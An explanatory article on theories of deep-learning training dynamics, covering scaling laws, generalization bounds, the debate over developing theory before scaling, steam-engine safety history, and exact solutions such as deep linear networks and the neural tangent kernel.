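# Theory of training dynamics and the scaling of large AI models

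## What is a theory of how large models learn?

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. A theory of training would let someone predict from the design of a training run how accurate the finished model will be, what structure will form inside it, and how it will behave on inputs outside those examples. Nobody has such a theory. Engineers found today's methods largely by trial and error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) accepts that theory plays little part in everyday practice but argues that one is emerging. Some researchers think a theory should come before anyone trains much more powerful models. Others expect it to develop alongside the models,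 or to arrive afterwards, as the theories of some earlier technologies did.

### A training run, step by step

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of arithmetic that uses these weights. It defines a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (here a stretch of text) and θ stands for all the weights. The function passes x through many layers of simple operations and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

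The data are text, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first and longest stage of training used about 5.5 trillion tokens of it. Training also needs a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For next-token prediction, the standard loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a token given 1/100 adds 4.6.

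Gradient descent then lowers the loss. The weights start at small random values, and each step applies the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. (Real runs estimate the gradient from a small batch of data at a time, and usually apply a refined version of the rule.)

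The learning rate, the number of layers, their width and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts. A model with a single weight shows why the choice of learning rate matters. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3, and the weight starts at 0. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.3, then to 0.57, and gradually approaches 3. With η = 2.5, it jumps to 7.5, then back to −3.75, and lands further from 3 each time. The safe range is easy to calculate for one weight, but for a model with 32 billion weights, developers mostly try some values and see which work.

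Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous general collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, keeps the same loss but applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and a scorer, such as a fixed rule for checking answers, grades them. In the arrangement that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes for Olmo 3, a separate program then uses the results to update the weights. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, observes that each method developers use to make a model well behaved is an existing training technique with different data, which is one reason a theory of training might bear on safety.

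The main Olmo 3 run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. About nine of those days went to the stages after pre-training, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each of those stages several times, varying the learning rate and other settings.

### Known equations, unknown results

An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step of training, which is far more than a neuroscientist can record from a brain. Simon and colleagues write that the obstacle to understanding how models learn is "not opacity, but complexity".

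A network with two weights already shows some of the complexity of training. The network f(x) = w₂w₁x is trained to output y, with the loss ½(y − w₂w₁x)². The gradient for w₁ is −(y − w₂w₁x)·w₂x, so how fast w₁ moves depends on the current value of w₂, and vice versa. If both start at exactly zero, neither ever moves, however high the loss. A large model has billions of weights that interact in this way, with nonlinear operations between the layers, and its training also depends on trillions of tokens of human writing whose statistical structure nobody has properly characterised. Running the equations forward is the same as training the model, so it takes as much compute as the training run and produces one more trained model, without a general rule for predicting the next.

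In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funded part of the work, Kunin compares designing a training run to designing a bridge. An engineer decides the shape of the bridge directly. Someone who designs a training run chooses the data, architecture and hyperparameters, which shape the final model only through the training process. The designer therefore cannot tell whether the model will work by inspecting those choices alone.

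### What people mean by a theory

At least three different things go by the name of theory here, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

Classical learning theory offers guarantees. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out its central result. A model's training error is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Choose a tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ. If the class of possible models is simple enough, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

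|training error − true risk| ≤ ε for every model in the class at once.

Simplicity here means low capacity, which is roughly a limit on how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The result holds for any data source, including the worst case.

Physics-style theory aims to predict quantities accurately, such as the loss that a typical run of a certain kind will reach or the learning rate that will work best, but it does not guarantee its predictions. It describes averages over many weights and examples, much as the gas law PV = nRT relates pressure, volume and temperature without following any single molecule. Such a theory can be wrong about a particular case, but an experiment that takes little compute will usually reveal the error.

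Mechanistic interpretability studies the features and computations inside a network to explain what algorithm a trained model has learned. Even an accurate forecast of the loss doesn't identify that algorithm. Hoogland points out that two models can reach the same loss in different ways, and that two models that behave identically in training can still behave differently in deployment.

### Why the classical guarantees fell short

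*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network large enough to memorise its training examples can still do well on new ones. This fits badly with the classical view that a network with far more parameters than training examples is in danger of memorising them and failing on anything new. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With the correct labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training images, but 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

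A bound that depends only on the class of networks must hold for both the run with correct labels and the run with random labels, because both use the same class. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. The bound must be at least that large, so it is useless for the run with correct labels, where the gap was 14 points. The usual precautions against memorising did not explain the difference either. With correct labels, the network reached 85.75% test accuracy without two of these precautions, training on distorted copies of the images and penalising large weights. Adding both raised it only to 89.05%.

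Sterkenburg and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose the labels contain noise, so even the best possible model errs with probability q. A network that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error, but its expected error rate on new data is at least q. The gap between the two is therefore at least q regardless of the amount of training data, and no valid upper bound on the gap can be smaller. Yet such networks often do well on new data, and making them larger can help. In a pattern called double descent, the error on new data falls as the network grows, rises near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again.

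The mathematics still holds, but the theorems describe what follows when the class of models is simple, and here it isn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes later bounds that depend on how far training moves the weights from a reference distribution. These bounds can be informative even when a model has more parameters than training examples. The successes it mentions are for networks at the scale of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and these networks are far smaller than large language models.

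The popular replacement is that gradient descent favours simple solutions among the many that fit. For linear models this has a precise meaning, since gradient descent settles on a solution with small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that for deep networks no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good performance on new data, and that the familiar word "simple" hides this gap. The objection seems fair, because researchers already knew that the networks worked before anyone proposed a definition of "simple" which implied that they would.

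The language model Olmo 3 had roughly 170 tokens of pre-training text per parameter, so it did not literally have more parameters than data. But the classical guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and many worries about advanced models concern inputs that come from elsewhere.

### Learning mechanics

The fullest current statement of the physics style is the paper that Simon and colleagues published in April 2026. They call the theory they expect learning mechanics, because learning is the movement of a model through the space of its possible weights, with gradients in the role of forces. They do not claim to have the theory yet. Their case that it is coming rests on five lines of evidence:

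- Some simplified networks have exact solutions, and these display habits of real networks, such as picking up the strongest patterns in the data first.
- The mathematics often becomes easier when a network's width or depth goes to infinity. The infinite-width case revealed a split between lazy training, in which internal features stay fixed, and rich training, in which the network learns new ones.
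- Simple formulas describe some large-scale measurements. The best known are scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation.
- Theorists can separate the effects of certain hyperparameters from the rest of training, well enough to carry some settings from a small model over to a large one.
- Networks with different architectures, data and objectives often develop similar internal representations, a hint that a common cause is there to be found.

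These pieces of evidence differ greatly in strength. The exact solutions are for networks much simpler than any in use, and no unified framework yet covers deep networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs. No theory yet explains the similarity of representations, and the observation itself depends on how one measures similarity.

Simon and colleagues argue that a finished theory should start from first principles, be stated mathematically, and agree with repeatable experiments. It should describe the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, while leaving out enough detail for people to understand it. It should also be useful, by reducing hyperparameter tuning, providing tools for designing datasets, and giving safety work rigorous foundations. Finally, it should specify where it breaks down, which they expect to happen for many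 small or specially built networks.

"Predictive" is a weaker term on this list than it sounds. They use it to mean making claims that simple, repeatable measurements support, so a theory could qualify by accounting for results that were already known.

### Before, alongside or after

Steam engines are the usual precedent for a technology that was developed before its theory. Simon and colleagues find them encouraging, along with aircraft, because people built both by trial and error, and the theories that followed, thermodynamics and aerodynamics, explained far more than the machines. Hoogland's account of the steam engine includes the accidents. In 1817 a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and the deeper theory took decades more. Both accounts are reasonable, but whether it is acceptable for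 theory to come later depends on how bad the accidents in the meantime can be, which may differ greatly between steam engines and large AI models.

Large AI models already exist, so "theory before" can only mean before further scaling. Developers would wait to scale until they could predict what a larger run will produce. "Alongside" means using partial results as they become ready and relying on tests and safeguards elsewhere. On either plan, a theory has to do more than explain the last model, because a theorist with enough freedom in the assumptions can usually derive a curve that has already been measured. A successful prediction made before the measurement is stronger evidence because it could have failed.

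By this standard, the field's record is thin. *Quick paper review*, an Alignment Forum response to Simon and colleagues, complains that work in learning mechanics has mostly served to "retrodict known empirical phenomena". It makes an exception for maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for changing the learning rate and the initial weights as a network gets wider. Theorists derived the rules from the infinite-width limit, and they imply that the best learning rate for a narrow network should be close to the best one for a wide network. In the experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best rate stayed nearly constant across widths under μP but drifted under the standard settings. The review still gives theory only partial credit, because one could also arrive at such rules by experiment or by rough argument from toy models.

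A scaling law fitted to small models can forecast the loss of a larger one before anybody trains it. But the slope of the curve is estimated from the small models, and no existing framework can reliably calculate it from the data and the architecture across realistic settings. The forecasts can therefore be right for years without anyone knowing why they work or when they will fail.

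## Why might the theory be needed before a model is scaled up?

Scaling laws forecast a larger model's loss, but people who want theory first mostly worry about things that loss doesn't measure, such as whether a model will do harm in a setting nobody tested. They make four main arguments, some about releasing a model, some about training it, and others only about what researchers should study in the meantime.

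### From tests to the world

Resolution, a nonprofit that does theory-led research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), starts from the difference between situations that developers control and situations that they don't. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue along similar lines. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

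- Developers can watch a model only in situations they control, such as training and the tests they have chosen.
- After release, the model works in situations they can't easily control, including long tasks out in the world.
- Two models can behave identically in the controlled situations and differently elsewhere.
- Only a principled account of why good behaviour arose can tell developers whether it will carry over.
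- So without such an account, developers have no sound basis for confidence before release.

Two models can agree on every test and still differ on other inputs. For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agree at x = 1, 2 and 3, but at x = 10 f gives 10 and g gives 514. A test at x = 4 would distinguish them, but some other function agrees with f on all four inputs and differs from it elsewhere. The same is true for any finite number of tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this problem in neural networks underspecification.

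The example shows only what is possible. Training doesn't pick a function at random, and its tendency to find some solutions rather than others (its inductive bias) might reliably lead to the well-behaved one, but nobody can currently say when it does.

There is decent evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where safety training turned out to be brittle. Further training on harmless data can weaken it, and so can putting a request in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training data. The paper also cites a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on standard test sets by relying on shortcuts in sentence structure, then failed on sentences designed to make those shortcuts fail.

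However, researchers discovered all of these failures by testing, without a theory of training. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that only a principled account is good enough. Developers also have other sources of evidence, such as releasing a model to a few users at first, monitoring it, and studying how earlier models behaved. Resolution makes the more cautious claim that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people). It also concedes that its own work will probably fall well short of a proof of safety.

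As it stands, the argument is about release. It applies to training only if a model could do harm before its release, or if a company wouldn't hold back a valuable model after training it.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Releasing a model gradually makes sense if developers can withdraw it when something goes wrong. In a 1960 passage that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Leveson (2004) writes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that as engineered systems become more costly and destructive, engineers need to put more effort into preventing the first accident as well as learning from past ones.

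In the case of AI, the argument is that a sufficiently capable system could cause irreversible harm. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures and correcting the design, but they couldn't do that after an irreversible failure. They would need to be confident that the system is safe before building it, and because they can't observe a system that doesn't exist yet, that confidence would have to come from theory.

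A clean record would be a poor substitute. Suppose each new generation of models carried a 26% chance of an unrecoverable disaster, independently of the others. A run of ten generations without a disaster would still happen about one time in twenty, so ten successes in a row can't rule out a risk that almost anyone would consider intolerable. (This ignores near misses and every other kind of evidence, which is a lot to ignore.)

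Most of the dispute about this argument is over whether a failure could be irreversible. But even someone who accepts that it could might doubt that what developers need to know before the system exists has to come from theory. Weaker systems also fail, mostly in recoverable ways, and developers might learn enough from those failures. The argument works only if the dangerous failures are of a kind that weaker systems don't display.

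A theory tested only on smaller models would also have to extrapolate. But researchers can try to check its stated assumptions for the larger model, whereas they cannot tell from a curve fitted to past results where it will stop holding. This is a real advantage, though it falls well short of certainty. Leveson's own remedy for the first accident was a better model of how accidents happen, including the part played by management and social organisation, which is different from a theory of how the machine works.

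### Repair after training

In a position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Biderman and colleagues object to what they call "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems on set to be sorted out in editing. Developers train a large model on lightly curated data, find that it behaves badly, and then look for further training or filtering to suppress the behaviour. Such repairs change the outputs but leave the cause in place, so the problem returns when conditions change. Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how training produces the behaviour.

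One example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's bias. Another example is Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google switched off primate recognition.

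They propose three abilities by which to judge whether the science is making progress, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict.** Forecast a property of the finished model from its set-up, ideally before the run begins. Scaling laws do this for loss. Forecasting which particular passages a model will memorise is much harder. An attempt in 2023, by a group that Biderman also led, used smaller models and early versions of the same model. The early versions were the better guide, but the group judged the method insufficient.
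- **Intervene.** Notice during training that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirect it. If a model is starting to memorise private material, for instance, developers could change the data before the memory sets in.
- **Design.** Choose the property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it. Nobody can yet do this even for an image generator that is meant to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them. Matching the training pictures to those rates isn't enough.

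An earlier abstract of *Position* called this a "hierarchy of scientific maturity" and described the top level as training that guarantees the desired properties. The final version's abstract describes training that "more reliably" produces them, although that version's conclusion still refers to a guarantee. The difference matters for safety because the argument from irreversibility requires a guarantee, and more reliable training only improves the odds.

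The final version also treats the three abilities as signs of progress, not as the goal. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a working recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why either method worked. Someone with no theory could in principle gain all three abilities, so they are useful for measuring progress but only weakly support the claim that theory is necessary.

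The best example of a prediction made in advance concerns memorisation. The developers of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found that the order of the text made no difference, but later work with better methods supported the guess. This counts as a real prediction, though a modest one, because it concerned only the direction of an effect. A sceptic might add that researchers kept testing the idea after the first results went against it.

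The argument depends on the claim that repairs made after training fail *because* they leave the cause in place. The evidence shows that such repairs are often brittle, but it doesn't show that a model shaped correctly from the start would be sturdier. That would require directly comparing repaired models with models shaped correctly from the start.

Biderman and colleagues think scale makes the problem worse, because success at one size gives limited guidance about the next. They argue mostly for developing theory alongside scaling, and don't ask anybody to stop scaling. They accept that developers under pressure to deploy need short-term safeguards, and want a science of training to supplement them.

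### Rules for a technology nobody can describe

Simon and colleagues expect that governments will need to regulate AI in some form. A rule has to specify what it forbids or requires, but nobody yet knows which properties of a large model matter most. They conclude that a theory that identified the relevant variables and mechanisms would make oversight and control easier.

The history of steamboats offers some support for this. In 1824 the US House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines, whose boilers were prone to explode. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had little time left in the session and almost no information about engines and boilers, and the resolution died.

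In 1852, though, Congress passed a law that seems to have worked without a full theory of why boilers burst. It required inspectors to examine passenger steamers at least once a year and to give their boilers a hydrostatic test, filling them with water under pressure to see whether they held. A nineteenth-century writer in Scientific American reported that explosions had been increasing until the law came in and were comparatively few afterwards. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, checked this kind of claim against data on explosions, deaths and traffic. They found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, which an 1838 law had not done, but that boilers had already been getting steadily safer per person-mile.

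It is hard to say which part of the 1852 law improved safety. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, lists reforms to the engineering workforce, new safety devices and a new inspection service among the law's changes. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's published research on boilers may have improved safety more than its rules did.

The main question is whether regulators need a theory or only a good measurement. The hydrostatic test was useful because it directly measured what mattered, the boiler's strength under pressure. Nobody has an equivalent test for large models that shows in advance how a model will behave in unfamiliar use. A theory might identify one, which seems to me the most defensible version of Simon and colleagues' point. But that is no reason to postpone regulation until the theory is ready. The failure of 1824 illustrates the danger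 of waiting, since the boats kept running without rules.

### Alchemy and its defenders

Researchers argued publicly about whether theory should come before practice in December 2017 at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award with Benjamin Recht for an influential older paper, told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that its methods worked but that researchers didn't understand why. His complaint was partly about the stakes. "If you're building photo sharing services, alchemy is fine," he said, but people were now building systems that govern health care and civil debate (quoted in *Making AI Intelligible*, 2024).

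Yann LeCun (2017), in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. LeCun, then at Facebook, listed inventions that came before the theory behind them: the lens and telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He explained this pattern by saying that theorists prefer to study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

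LeCun also argued that insisting on theory can hold a field back. Neural networks worked in many applications, but nobody could prove that their training would converge on a good solution. By his account, researchers therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This is a serious drawback of requiring theory first. The harm in this case was lost performance, though, so the example offers little guidance on what to do when the method that works might also be dangerous.

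The two sides were closer than their exchange suggested, and neither proposed that engineers should wait for a theory. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that by "rigor" he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and that they weren't asking the field to slow down. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021) reports that LeCun later insisted in a lecture that deep learning needs a theory.

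*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a response to the exchange, compares cryptography to alchemy too, in the period before it had modern mathematical foundations. Cryptography may be a better precedent for safety than anything on LeCun's list, because a cipher can withstand every attack its designer thinks of and still be broken by one the designer missed.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes much further than LeCun, claiming that for complex systems of this kind practice necessarily comes before theory and may outpace it forever. Its main evidence is that Claude Shannon studied next-letter prediction in 1948, yet no theory between then and 2020 predicted that the same task, at a large enough scale, would produce reasoning and conversation. That is a fair description of the past, but a failure to predict something doesn't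 show that prediction was impossible. If the paper's claim is true, requiring a theory before scaling would in practice prevent any further scaling.

### What the steam engine can and can't show

Hoogland compares the UK's AI Security Institute to the parliamentary committee that followed the Norwich boiler explosion of 1817. He likens models that are easier to interpret to wrought iron, guardrails to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. The committee also wanted longer-term research. He credits one later field, the study of critical phenomena, with helping to explain when mechanical systems suddenly break.

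Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more generally that tinkering is enough while a technology stays near familiar conditions, but that theory becomes critical once people push it far outside them. Their most persuasive example is nuclear power, which they say could not be run safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics.

The same history also supports LeCun, since steam engines came before the theory that explained them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) quotes the French engineer Sadi Carnot's complaint that people were still trying to improve steam engines "almost by chance", but without those engines he would have had little to explain. Theorists of deep learning probably needed large models to study, similarly. But large models now exist, so this history doesn't show whether theorists need still larger ones.

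Leveson's account complicates both readings. Engineers quickly learned much about thermodynamics, how steam acted in the cylinder, and the strength of materials. They understood much less about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion affected it, and why it burst. She writes that attempts to make boilers safer failed for that reason, and that accident rates fell rapidly only well after the middle of the century, once engineers understood how boilers generate steam.

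This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Langlois and colleagues that safety per person-mile improved from the beginning. The sources may disagree partly because they count different things. If traffic triples while the risk per person-mile halves, deaths still rise by half, and things appear to the public to be getting worse. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels, takes a position between the two. It says progress was largely empirical for decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents, and that explosions were frequent because people built high-pressure boilers before they properly understood how boilers fail.

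The history of aircraft suggests that systematic measurement can improve on tinkering before a full theory exists. As Biderman and colleagues recount, the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables that were good enough to build from, although they didn't explain lift. Scaling laws have a similar status today, but they describe loss, and no one has comparable tables for the behaviours that worry safety researchers.

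Useful machines have often come before their theory, and the theory has often depended on them. This history doesn't establish that the same order is acceptable for a technology whose failures might be permanent, because boilers burst one at a time and left engineers alive to investigate. Leveson's boiler example also raises the question of what the theory has to explain, which slogans about "theory first" ignore. Engineers knew a lot about how an engine turned heat into work while boilers were still exploding for reasons they didn't understand. Researchers could likewise learn to predict a model's loss very accurately while knowing little about when the model will misbehave.

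## Which learning problems can be solved exactly?

The only known way to find out what the training equations produce for a large model is to run them. But for a few much simpler networks, theorists can write a formula for what the network has learned at every moment of training. Simon and colleagues compare these networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about systems they can't solve.

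The output of a real network, f(x; θ), is nonlinear in both the input x and the weights θ. Most exact solutions come from removing one of these nonlinearities.

### Linear in the input

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear operations between its layers. Each layer only multiplies by a matrix, so a network with two layers computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x.

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network represent anything new. It does change how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case under three assumptions:

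- The inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. Everything the network can learn is then in the correlations between inputs and outputs. These split into separate components, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. In a dataset of animals and their properties, a strong component might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one canaries from robins.
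- The starting weights are small and aligned with the components, so that each component has its own path through the hidden layer.
- Training follows gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The components then never interfere with each other. Take one of strength s, and let a be the weight from its input pattern into the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The product u = ab measures how much of the component the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. The two weights follow

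da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

which is how the two-weight network w₂w₁x behaves as well. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The factor u makes learning slow at the start, when the weights are tiny, and the factor (s − u) makes it slow again at the end. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

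where one unit of time is 1/η steps at learning rate η.

Suppose a task has two components, of strengths 3 and 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001. The formula gives the time at which the network has learned each fraction of them:

| Strength | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the network has learned half of the strong component, it has learned about 1.4% of the weak one. The total loss, ½(3 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)², therefore falls in steps. It starts near 5, drops quickly to about 0.5, levels off, and then falls again towards zero. Smaller starting weights make the flat stretch longer.

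This ordering comes entirely from the second layer. In a network with one layer, which follows du/dt = s − u, every component reaches its halfway point at t ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength. If the hidden layer is too narrow to carry all the components, the two-layer network ends up with the strongest ones that fit. Its loss has no bad local minima, only saddle points, which are flat spots where some direction still leads down.

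Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of two networks that broke its assumptions. One was a linear network that started from small random weights, and the other had a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer. The task had 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree of categories. Both networks followed the formula reasonably well, though they learned somewhat later than it predicted. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

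Simulations had already shown plateaus followed by sudden improvement, so the theory explained a known pattern. It also yielded a new result, that a very deep linear network need not learn much more slowly than a shallow one if its starting matrices are orthogonal (roughly, they rotate their input without stretching it). Saxe and colleagues then showed that orthogonal starting weights keep gradients from exploding or fading in deep nonlinear networks if the gain of each layer is set correctly. This is a modest example of an exactly solved toy model suggesting something to try in a more realistic one.

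Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too. According to Simon and colleagues, factors such as smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients and a penalty on large weights strengthen the bias toward a few strong components.

### Linear in the weights

The other simplification keeps the network nonlinear in x but approximates it by a straight line in θ. Around the starting weights θ₀,

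f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output at x changes as each weight changes. This first-order Taylor expansion is accurate as long as the weights stay close to where they started.

Training a model like this turns out to be a much older method in disguise. With the squared loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training examples, gradient flow moves the weights by

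dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

The output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, therefore changes by

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much correcting the output at xᵢ also changes the output at x, and it is large when the same weights strongly affect both outputs. If K stays fixed during training, the outputs can be computed without tracking the weights, and training amounts to kernel regression, which statisticians understand well. The trained model's output at x is its starting output plus a sum of terms cᵢK(x, xᵢ), with the coefficients cᵢ chosen to fit the training examples.

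In a real network, K depends on the current weights and so changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change disappears as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide. In that limit, the kernel starts as a function determined only by the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. Each neuron's activity changes less as the layers widen, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output.

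A fixed kernel has a set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error along each pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), so the network again learns some patterns before others. In a deep linear network, this order depends on the task, because the strength s comes from the correlation between inputs and outputs. With a fixed kernel, the architecture and the inputs alone determine λ, so the order is set before the network receives any labels.

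### Predicting test error

The kernel also gives a formula for test error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived a simple version of a result that other groups had reached with heavier mathematics. They give each pattern a "learnability" between 0 and 1,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and choose the constant κ so that, without any extra regularisation, the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. Patterns thus compete for a fixed budget, and a kernel that is better at learning one is worse at learning others. If the thing to be learned is pattern i, with unit size and no noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

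n/(n − ΣLⱼ²) · (1 − Lᵢ)².

For example, take a kernel with 5 strong patterns (λ = 4) and 30 weak ones (λ = 0.25), and train on 10 examples. Then κ = 1, because this gives each strong pattern a learnability of 0.8 and each weak one 0.2, for a total of 5 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 = 10. The expected error is about 0.07 if the target is a strong pattern and 1.14 if it is a weak one. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The trained model does worse than that on a weak pattern because it fits the examples partly with stronger patterns.

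The fixed budget is a theorem, but the error formula relies on an approximation that the researchers tested only by experiment. The formula closely matched the results of networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each, on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, it still held for networks as narrow as 20 neurons.

This counts as prediction because the forecast doesn't require training the network. It does require knowing the data distribution and the right answers, which the researchers estimated from a large sample for the image tasks. The theory can also predict failure. In the parity task, a model reads a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. For 21 bits, the budget argument implies that any kernel that treats all directions of the input alike, as the NTK of a fully connected network does, needs at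 least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings, to get its squared error below 0.25.

Some of the framework's other successes are explanations of results that were already known. In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that a network's test performance after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of its training set until the network has fitted the whole set. *The Eigenlearning Framework* explains this by dividing training into an early period, when learning is limited by training time, and a later one, when it is limited by the amount of data.

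The starting kernel is also somewhat informative about networks that leave the fixed-kernel regime. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) measured how well various tasks aligned with the kernel before training, and found that this alignment ranked the tasks well by how hard they were for ordinary deep networks.

But a ranking is much weaker than an error rate. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic settings where real networks improve faster with more data than their kernels do. This is worse for the theory than a constant gap, because the ratio between the two errors keeps growing. If one model's error falls as n^(−0.5) and another's as n^(−0.25), a hundred times more data cuts the first error tenfold and the second only about threefold. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran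 also found that the kernel kept changing through most of training, although the theory requires it to stay fixed.

### Lazy and rich training

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on the scale of the network's output. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions multiplied by some factor. At the start of training, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √m. A factor of 1/√m therefore gives the output a size that doesn't grow or shrink with m, so it seems the natural choice.

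During training, however, the neurons can all shift in a helpful direction, so their shifts add up instead of cancelling. With a factor of 1/√m, each of 10,000 neurons has to change its contribution by only 0.01 to change the output by 1. As the width goes to infinity, the change each neuron needs goes to zero. In this limit, called lazy training, the internal features stay fixed and the NTK fully describes training.

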